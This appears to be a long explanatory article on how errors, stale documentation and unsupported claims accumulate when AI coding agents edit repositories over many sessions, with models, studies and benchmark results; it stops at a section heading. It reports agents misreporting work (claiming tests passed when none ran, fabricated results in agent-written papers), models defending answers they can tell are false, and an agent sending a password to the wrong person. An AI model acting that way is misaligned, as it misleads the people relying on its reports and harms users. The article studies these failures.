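# How errors and unsupported claims build up when AI agents maintain code and documentation

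## What an agent maintains and how its parts fall out of step

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read files, edit them and run commands until it stops and reports back. Developers use such agents to maintain software, and research groups use them to run experiments and write up the results. Over weeks of this work, an agent edits the code, the user instructions, the tables of measured results and the written conclusions. Each of these contains statements about the others, so an edit to one can make a statement in another false. An agent can also write something that was false from the start. Agents in later sessions read these statements and work from them. Most research on the problem dates from 2026.

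### The project and its files

Agents usually work in a repository, which holds all of a project's files, including documentation, and the revision history of each. A commit is one recorded change to a file or set of files. Git, the program that keeps the history, gives every commit a unique identifier and records who made it and when. The author usually adds a commit message, a short description of the change. To get approval before a change goes in, someone can propose it in a pull request, which the repository's collaborators can discuss and then accept or reject.

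The README is a text file and often the first thing a visitor sees. It typically covers what the project does, why it is useful and how to get started, according to GitHub's *About the repository README file*. Many projects also include a benchmark table, which lists measured results, such as running times or accuracy scores, for particular versions of the program on a fixed test.

A person or an agent copies the numbers in a benchmark table from the output of a run, normally a log or result file. Git records that a file changed, but not that a sentence in another file depended on it. Many repositories run automatic tests after each commit, but those tests check the code, so a README with an outdated number passes unless someone has written a specific check for it.

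### What happens in a session

A session starts with an instruction such as "fix the failing tests". *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, executes the tool calls that the model requests and feeds the output back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same process in OpenAI's Codex. The harness queries the model repeatedly, adding the output of the last tool call each time, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

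That closing message is the agent's self-report. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The harness also keeps an action log, recording tool calls as they happen. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file. The model generates the self-report, as it does the commit message and any new lines in the README, and nothing in the basic loop forces what the model writes to agree with the log.

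Agents can also lose information during long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could fill it in a single turn. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Delegation has a similar effect. When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, it gets back only a summary, without the subagent's tool calls. In both cases, the agent's context can still contain a claim like "the benchmark improved" but no longer contain the output showing by how much and on which version.

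An agent loses more between sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Claude Code users can reopen an old conversation, but an ordinary new session starts without one. It loads an instruction file, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which people record how the project works. It also loads the start of a memory file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, containing notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. The agent has to look up anything else. Anthropic's proposal for long projects is designed around these fresh starts. One agent sets up the environment, and in each later session an agent makes some progress and leaves files for the next. The project's documents therefore serve as the agent's memory, and a wrong line in them can mislead the agent in any session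 where it reads that line.

### Hallucination and its reference point

An agent hallucinates when it says or does something that its inputs and observations do not support. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for this behaviour, sorts hallucinated actions by whether they conflict with the task instructions, the agent's past actions, or the environment as the agent currently observes it. In one case, an agent has to message Mark Johnson. Its attempt to switch chats fails and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike Chen, but the agent acts as though the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

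Mistakes are a wider category than hallucinations. An agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software has made an error without inventing anything. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for code in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. They describe hallucinated code as code that looks plausible but relies on fabricated or unsupported elements, such as a call to `np.linear_regression`, a function that NumPy does not have.

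The definition doesn't say what counts as support when sources disagree. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that before calling a claim a hallucination, one must name the reference that decides what is true, the part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. This is a stricter test for hallucination than lack of support, since an unsupported claim may be unknown rather than false.

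Suppose an agent reads an outdated README and repeats a number from it. The sentence is true when checked against the README but false when checked against the current code. Under the support-based definition, the agent has not hallucinated, because its input supported the sentence. A count of hallucinations could miss this kind of error, so it helps to have a separate word, desynchronisation, for when two parts of a project that should agree no longer do. Documentation drift is desynchronisation between documentation and whatever it describes.

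### Four ways a written claim goes wrong

Some claims were never true. The worst are fabrications, which report results that no run produced. Others include arithmetic errors and a README's recommendation of a function that does not exist.

Other claims were true when someone wrote them but became false because something else changed. These are stale statements. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) traces a small example in pyflow, a framework for analysing code. Pyflow's AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 those tests moved to another folder, but two later edits of AGENTS.md left the old command in place.

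Instruction files also go out of date in large projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that a file of agent guidance at Supabase listed version 18 of the React interface library for 13 days after the dashboard had moved to version 19. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Xu and Wu also explain why such lines are easy to overlook. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. If the team switches to a different method, that description becomes false even though the line still reads as an ordinary command.

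An agent can also report a real number but attach it to the wrong experiment, metric or run, an error called misattribution. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), an audit of papers written by research agents, describes one paper that reports a result of 0.1000 for a model component. The value 0.1000 occurs 24 times in that agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number did not come from the result the sentence describes. A checker who only searched the files for the number would have accepted the claim. To catch the error, a checker needs provenance, the recorded path from a claim back to the run, file or source that produced it.

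Another fault is presenting a claim as established when nobody has checked it, even though it may well be correct. Mehtiyev and colleagues show how close an agent can come to this without making anything up. They planted a bug in pyflow and had an agent fix it with the outdated test command still in place. The command found no tests to run, but the shell reported success because the agent had passed the output through `tail`, a utility that prints only the last lines. The agent made two further attempts and did verify its fix. If it had stopped after the first attempt and reported that the tests passed, that claim would have been unchecked despite the success code.

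The categories overlap, since a stale claim has usually gone unchecked as well, but they are worth separating because they need different repairs. A stale figure needs a new measurement, a misattributed one needs its correct source, and a fabricated one must be removed, at least until someone runs the experiment.

### An invented example in five iterations

In an invented project, an agent maintains a program over separate sessions. The program converts weather records from one format to another. "Speed-up" is the running time of version 1 divided by the running time of the current version.

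1. The agent rewrites part of the program and runs the benchmark. The test file takes 50 seconds where version 1 took 90, a speed-up of 1.8. The agent adds a line to the README: "1.8 times as fast as version 1, measured 3 March". Code, result file and README agree.
2. A second session adds a step that validates the input. The benchmark would now take 69 seconds, so the real speed-up is 1.3. The session runs only the tests, which examine the output and not the speed, and they pass. This is the desynchronisation. Every sentence the agent wrote in this session may be accurate, but a reader who takes the README figure for the current speed is now wrong.
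3. A third session writes a project summary. It reads the README, does not run the benchmark, and writes that "the current version is nearly twice as fast". This is the hallucination. The session had seen a measurement from 3 March and nothing at all about the speed of the current version.
4. A fourth session copies the sentence into a guide for new users. The copy matches its source, so the agent has invented nothing new, but a second document now contains the false claim. Accumulation starts here.
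5. A fifth session has to decide whether a nightly job needs two machines. The job took ten hours with version 1 and must finish within six. Working from "nearly twice as fast", the agent expects a little over five hours and deletes the code that split the job between machines. At the real speed-up of 1.3 the job takes about 7.7 hours. This is accumulation of a costlier sort, because the program's design now rests on the claim.

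The label on iteration 3 is debatable. Rounding 1.8 to "nearly twice" is loose but defensible, and the summary would still have been true of March if it had kept the date. The word "current" is the unsupported part. If the README line had been undated, the agent would have had some reason to read 1.8 as the present figure, and the error would look more like a stale statement passed along. As in the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the label depends on what information the agent had in the session.

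Accumulation is growth in the number or reach of unsupported claims over successive edits. It happens when such claims arise faster than anyone repairs them, or when later work builds on them, as in the fifth iteration. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this within a single task. An agent never observes the full state of its environment, so it works from an internal estimate. It computes each new estimate from the previous one, its memory, its last action and what it observes next, so an early error can carry through many steps. In the invented project, the documents serve as that estimate, and they persist after the session ends.

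Repair also takes more work as the iterations go on. After iteration 2, a maintainer could have fixed the error with one benchmark run and one edited line. After iteration 5, the maintainer must also restore the deleted code and correct the summary and the guide, which a text search for "1.8" would miss because neither contains that figure.

### Confirmed mismatches, unverifiable claims and the scoring of checks

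A maintainer who reruns that benchmark and gets 1.3 has a confirmed mismatch, meaning a claim and a record that contradicts it. Suppose the README also says that the program uses 40% less memory than version 1, but no log of the measurement survives and nobody can run version 1 any more. That claim is unverifiable because the surviving records neither confirm nor contradict it, though it could be true.

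Careful audits distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. An audit that merges the two will make a project with poor record-keeping look dishonest. When the human annotators working with Alfaqeeh and colleagues could find no source for a number, they labelled it "not found". The study expressly does not treat this label as a finding of fabrication, since an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), which deals with numbers in agent-written papers, the auditing agent gives separate verdicts for wrong numbers and for unsupported ones, which "no raw data, config or script can back".

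A check's performance can be measured by its recall, the share of the real errors that it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are real errors. If a project contains 20 errors and a check raises 12 flags, 9 of them correct, the check's recall is 9/20, or 45%, and its precision is 9/12, or 75%. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to know all the errors beforehand, so researchers often plant them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested a documentation audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a repository with 47 known stale statements. A single run found about half of them, and at least 93% of its findings were correct. A maintainer could act on nearly everything that audit flagged, but could not assume that the sentences it left unflagged were true.

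Some studies apply precision and recall to the opposite task. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies good claims instead of flagging bad ones. Its precision is the share of certified numbers that people judged traceable to the right source, and its recall is the share of traceable numbers that it certified. The checker has high precision but low recall. More than half of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so anyone who read "not certified" as "false" would have rejected more sound numbers than bad ones.

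## Theory: how errors accumulate over repeated edits

The simplest model of accumulation follows a fixed set of claims, all true at the start, through a series of edits. At each edit, every true claim has the same chance, *a*, of becoming false. The agent might rewrite the claim wrongly, or it might change the code that the claim describes. If nobody ever repairs anything, a claim is still true after *n* edits only if it survived every one of them, which has probability (1 − a)^n. The expected false share is therefore

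1 − (1 − a)^n

and it climbs towards 100% for any *a* above zero.

Now suppose that each edit also gives every false claim a chance *r* of becoming true again. The false claims after an edit are the old ones that stayed false plus the true ones that just broke:

new share = (1 − r) × old share + a × (1 − old share)

Starting from zero, this works out to

a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)^n]

The bracketed term approaches 1 as the number of edits grows, so the false share levels off at *a*/(*a* + *r*). The table uses illustrative values, *a* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.10, which are not taken from any study.

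| Edits | False share without repair | False share with repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |

Edits keep introducing errors after the share of false claims levels off. In a project with 300 claims, the number of false claims levels off at 50, and each edit still makes about five true claims false and corrects about five false ones. That level depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*, so an agent that makes half as many errors but also repairs half as many reaches the same level more slowly.

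Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence for a model that answers a question and then gets several chances to revise its answer. Their two parameters are the chance that a correct answer survives a revision, corresponding to 1 − a, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, corresponding to *r*. They estimated both from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions matched closely for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets. Initial accuracy did not affect final accuracy, as the formula implies.

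This is decent evidence that the recurrence can describe real models, but the setup made a good fit more likely. In each round, the model's input was only its latest answer and a prompt to answer again. An agent working in a repository has much more context, and it makes many edits without trying to check the README.

### What constant rates leave out

Repair rates vary within a real project because tests and users catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Suppose that tests cover half of a project's claims, and each false claim in that half has a 0.5 chance of being repaired per edit, while nobody ever repairs the other half. With *a* = 0.02, about 4% of the tested claims and 64% of the untested ones are false after 50 edits, or 34% overall. Using the average repair rate of 0.25 in the formula gives only 7%. A project can therefore have mostly correct code and mostly false documentation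 even when the formula gives a low error rate for the project as a whole.

Copying a false claim into several files also makes it slower to remove. If the claim is in one file and each edit has a 10% chance of fixing it, fixing it takes 10 edits on average. If it is in three files and each copy needs its own repair, clearing all three takes about 18. In the meantime, an agent that reads an uncorrected copy can write the error back into a file that someone has already fixed, which the formula doesn't account for.

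It also counts all claims equally, though some matter much more because later work depends on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, uses the term "history error accumulation" for cases in which an early error, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, stays in the agent's working material and later steps reuse the faulty table or plan as if it were correct. As the task gets longer, agents increasingly fix the local symptom instead of re-checking the assumption behind it, and the final output can be internally consistent but wrong.

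A modest share of false claims also does more harm when a conclusion depends on several claims. At the 17% plateau, five claims have only about a 40% chance of all being true, assuming that they fail independently. The deleted code in the five-iteration example shows the damage that even one false claim can do.

### Self-conditioning

The chance of a new error may also rise with the number of errors already present. A language model learns to produce text that fits its context, and during a long task the context fills up with the model's own output, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, named this effect self-conditioning and tested it with a task whose individual steps are trivial. The model is given a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number assigned to it. On each turn, it looks up the number for a given word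 and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50%.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake was not counted again. Even after a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial value, so length alone reduced accuracy. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Increasing model size did not reduce this further drop, which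 also affected the very large models.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in a setting more like an agent's work, using Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. However, hard tasks cause both failed actions and bad outcomes, so this gap is weak evidence that a history of failed actions causes later failure.

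The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions, leaving the simulated house and the number of remaining moves unchanged. This lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Inserting neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Compared with the matching neutral text, the failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points. So failed actions do reduce later success, but by much less than one might infer from the 33-point gap, at least for up to three failures.

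Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, avoid the problem. In the running-total task, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution to the problem at hand and told them to verify it first. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, though it lost about six points on a similar set from 2025. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect on most benchmarks. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round.

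Document maintenance looks more like the draft experiment than the running total, since an agent can't revise a README without reading it. The small losses for GPT-5 suggest that the stronger models of 2026 may resist bad drafts fairly well. But in *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when the conversation contained an uncorrected wrong answer. In smaller models, raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by a further 14% or more. Training on conversations with planted errors improved results under bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so training can at least partly correct the weakness.

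An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) is probably the closest analogue to a stale benchmark figure. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count on every line. With its history unaltered, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one line of the history so that the count was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps.

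One reminder was much less reliable. In a related test, irrelevant text before each message caused errors in the count, and Serval supplied the true value once, just after the first error. Of 15 runs, four recovered for good, four recovered and later relapsed, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. The task told the model to carry the previous count forward, so it is not very surprising that the errors persisted. An agent does much the same when it writes each project summary from the last one. After a correction, the wrong number also stays in the history, where the model can pick it up again, just as an agent can pick up an uncorrected copy in another file.

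In the formula, self-conditioning makes *a* grow with the false share. Suppose, again only for illustration, that *a* starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.01 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the false share. With *r* = 0.10, the plateau rises from 17% to 36%.

Starting new sessions should weaken this feedback. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for longer when they could see only the most recent turns, and a new session removes the old conversation altogether. But the project files remain, so any feedback between sessions must pass through them. None of these experiments measured how strong that feedback is.

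### Snowballing within an answer

Well before agents were common, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described a similar effect within single answers, which it called hallucination snowballing. On three sets of questions built for the study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then backed it up with a false explanation. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so the models were making claims they could recognise as false, apparently because they had already committed to an answer.

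*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides newer evidence from long factual answers by Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71.

The larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim, whether or not the previous claim was supported. As size increased, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. The paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the larger model's errors were more clustered.

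The topic must cause some of the clustering, since a model that knows little about a subject will get several things wrong in a row. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the clustering remained. If it also occurs in documentation, a maintainer who finds one false sentence should check the neighbouring ones.

### The half-life model and its critics

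Errors can also be measured by whether an agent completes a whole task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The data came from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and recorded how long each takes a person. Under this constant hazard, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

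This model is the no-repair formula with minutes in place of edits. It would hold exactly if a task were a chain of subtasks that failed independently, and any one failure ruined the whole task. The model makes testable predictions from a single parameter. For example, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For 99% success, tasks would have to be about one seventieth as long as for 50%.

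Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to make the optimistic point that halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. An agent with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99% extends that to about 69 steps.

Errors can be reversed, because agents rerun failing tests and fix what they broke. Errors are also not independent, since the self-conditioning results show that one mistake can make another more likely. The half-life model leaves out both effects. The first would slow the decline and the second would speed it up, so the true curve could fall more slowly or more quickly than the model predicts.

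Studies of text generation have reached different conclusions about how quickly accuracy falls as the output gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, depend on distant context. The rest get easier to predict as the text goes on, so accuracy should usually decline more slowly than an exponential curve. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found that accuracy on repetitive prediction tasks fell abruptly at lengths of roughly 10 to 300. It explains the drop with a mathematical model in which errors at different positions influence one another. Without that influence, the model reduces to the ordinary exponential curve. The two results concern different kinds of output, and neither applies directly to a README.

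Human performance already seemed to fit a universal half-life poorly. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant half-life, they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is lower. The fitted value was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, this means that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it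 is to fail in the next minute.

That reading may also be wrong, because the falling hazard could come from differences between tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. The same can happen with claims in a document. Suppose half of them are fragile and have a 10% chance of breaking per edit, while the other half are sturdy and have a 0.2% chance. The first edit breaks 5.1% of the true claims on average. After 50 edits, nearly all the claims that are still true are sturdy, so the rate falls to about 0.26% even though no individual claim has become safer. A forecast based on the initial 5.1% would put the false share at 93% after 50 edits, but the actual share is 55%.

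*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that fitting METR's success curves more carefully can't remove this ambiguity. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, the fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents. The same success curve can arise even when the hazard rises during every task, so a low *k* is not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

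Running each task several times helps, because agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ. Zhao describes an anonymous concurrent study that used this method and obtained corrected values above 1, meaning a rising hazard. But the correction assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

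The largest single cause of the drop was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so much of the drop came from the amount the model had to read rather than from accumulated mistakes. A growing repository could therefore raise an agent's *a* even if every file in it were correct.

Unlike METR's task data, experiments on documents let researchers follow the same claims through every edit. Even so, the number of errors could level off for at least two reasons: repairs may have caught up with new errors, or the fragile claims may all have broken early. To tell these apart, researchers need to count breakages and repairs separately.

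## Experiments on repeated editing of the same document

To measure how much a model damages a document, researchers can have it edit the document many times and compare the result with the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) presents DELEGATE-52, which is probably the fullest test of this kind. The test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes and fiction.

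### How DELEGATE-52 works

Scoring an edited document normally requires either a human reviewer or a correct answer for comparison. Laban and colleagues avoided needing either by making every edit reversible. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is told first to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and then to merge those files into one ledger in date order. This pair of edits is called a round trip, and a model that made no mistakes would end up with the original ledger.

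Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees only the current files and one instruction. Laban told VentureBeat that the models do not know whether a step is forward or backward, so they cannot simply undo their last edit.

The next round trip starts from the ledger the model produced, including any errors. It might convert the amounts to euros and back, and the one after that might convert the ledger to another accounting program's format and back. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. Most documents come with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the pairs repeat in a new order once the model has done them all. The model is also given 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files, called distractors. For the ledger, these include the organisation's reimbursement policy.

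The reconstruction score, RS@k, is the similarity between the original document and the version after *k* interactions. A round trip is two interactions, so RS@20 compares the original with the version after ten round trips. For each kind of document, a program splits both versions into their parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

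Suppose a ledger has 200 equally weighted entries. If 190 remain after editing and ten of those have wrong amounts, 180 are correct and the score is 90%.

Easier ways of comparing documents worked poorly. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. When the two versions were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked much like the originals. A maintainer who asks a model whether a rewritten file still means the same thing could have the same problem.

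The method may score models slightly too high, because a half-finished forward edit is easier to reverse than a complete one. In a sample of 12,409 steps, GPT 5.4 judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of steps, but only part of it in 17%.

### Results for 19 models

The table shows average scores, in per cent, for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | 1 round trip | 5 round trips | 10 round trips |
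| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short test would have ranked some models wrongly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

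Results also varied a lot between kinds of document. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scored at least 98% after ten round trips. Python was the only domain where most models met that standard (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 domains.

Longer documents lost more of their content. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those of about 10,000. Laban and colleagues say that the effects of document size and the number of edits compound multiplicatively, but their figures don't show that. Each extra 1,000 tokens reduced the share preserved by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. If that loss had grown by 0.7 points with each round trip, it would have reached 7 points after ten.

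Removing irrelevant "distractor" files from the model's context raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 after ten. The 0.4-point gap may be mostly noise, so the exact growth is uncertain. For GPT 5.1, the benefit about doubled, from 3.3 to 6.5 points. A test with a single edit would therefore understate how much distractor files lower scores.

### Rare large failures

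Most individual documents did not decline steadily, although the average scores did. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Such failures caused between 81% and 97% of each tested model's losses, with GPT 5.4 at 81%. In other round trips, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly.

About 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5% and 38%. The stronger models had critical failures later and less often, but they were not much better at avoiding small errors.

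This makes spot checks risky, because someone could check the first three edits, find nothing wrong and stop just before the edit that ruins the file. VentureBeat concluded that people should review the work as it proceeds, not only at the end. Laban recommended building applications around short, transparent tasks.

The reconstruction score measures how much content changed, regardless of how much the change matters. A single false sentence, like "nearly twice as fast" in the weather-converter example, would barely change a long document's score, even if the consequences were serious. So although large failures explain most of the lost content, they may not explain most of the harm.

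Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption by counting the parts of each document before and after editing. In the illustrative ledger, the ten missing entries count as five points of deletion and the ten wrong amounts as five points of corruption. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

The counts are a rough guide, since a model that drops five entries and invents five others leaves the total unchanged. A second analysis, which labelled failures one by one, found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures. In both analyses, the strongest models' failures were mostly corrupted content, which is harder to notice than deletion because the file doesn't get shorter.

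### Comparison with a constant rate of loss

GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. Under the no-repair formula, preserving the same share of what remained in each later round trip would leave 56% after ten, but the observed score was 71.5%. All 19 models scored higher than their first round trip would predict.

The loss slowed over time. In the first round trip, GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of what was left, compared with 4.0% in the fourth and 0.8% in the tenth.

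GPT 5.4 did less damage to documents when it repeated the same edits than when the edits varied. In a control experiment, Laban and colleagues had it repeat a single pair of edits ten times, and its score fell from 94.0% after the first round trip to 87.1% after the tenth. With varied edits on the same set of documents, its score fell from 94.7% to 66.9%. A model that repeats an edit seems to settle into a form of the document that it can reproduce. Many of the later round trips in the main experiment were repeats, so a project that kept needing new kinds of edit would probably have larger losses than the headline figures.

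But repetition can't explain the whole slowdown, because the rate of loss was already falling over the first four round trips, before any edits could repeat.

Another likely reason is that some content is much more fragile than the rest, as in the discussion of half-lives. As an illustration, GPT 5.4's scores after one and ten round trips would fit if 30% of the content lost 18% of what remained in every round trip and the other 70% lost only 0.4%.

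| Round trips | Observed (%) | Constant rate (%) | Fragile and sturdy content (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 71.4 |
| 50 | 58.7 | 5.3 | 57.3 |

The last observed figure comes from a separate run of 100 interactions, in which GPT 5.4 scored 72.9% after ten round trips. The mixture comes close to that last figure without having been fitted to it. This shows that the slowdown can occur without the model getting better at editing, but it doesn't prove that the mixture is right, especially since the long run consisted mostly of repeated edits. The near-perfect results for Python and much worse results elsewhere also suggest that fragility varies widely.

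The timing of critical failures also fits this explanation. If the risk for each document had stayed at the 14% seen in the first round trip, about 78% of GPT 5.4's runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth, but 55% did. The documents that survived the early rounds were probably easier to begin with, though repeated edits would also have lowered the later risk.

Some errors also disappeared in later steps. The drops in GPT 5.4's scores add up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but the net loss was only 28.5, so the documents must have regained about four points. For instance, a later step might correct a syntax error that had stopped the parser from reading part of a file. Four points is too little to explain the 16-point gap between the constant-rate prediction and the result.

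Early errors can also leave less material for later edits to damage. In the worst-scoring round trips, the model could no longer carry out the instructions in about 8% of the sampled steps, because earlier errors had removed the material those instructions referred to. This matters more for weak models than for GPT 5.4.

Laban and colleagues saw no plateau in the score in runs of 100 interactions. With the four GPT models they tested, documents ended with between 33% and 59% of their content and were still losing some. Repair should eventually make the score level off, but these runs were too short to show whether it does.

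The average rate of loss fell instead of rising, so any self-conditioning that carried over from one session to the next through the files was too weak to outweigh the other effects. It could still exist within individual documents. Giving a model the same edit on a clean copy and on a damaged one would be a better test.

### Tools and the argument over the harness

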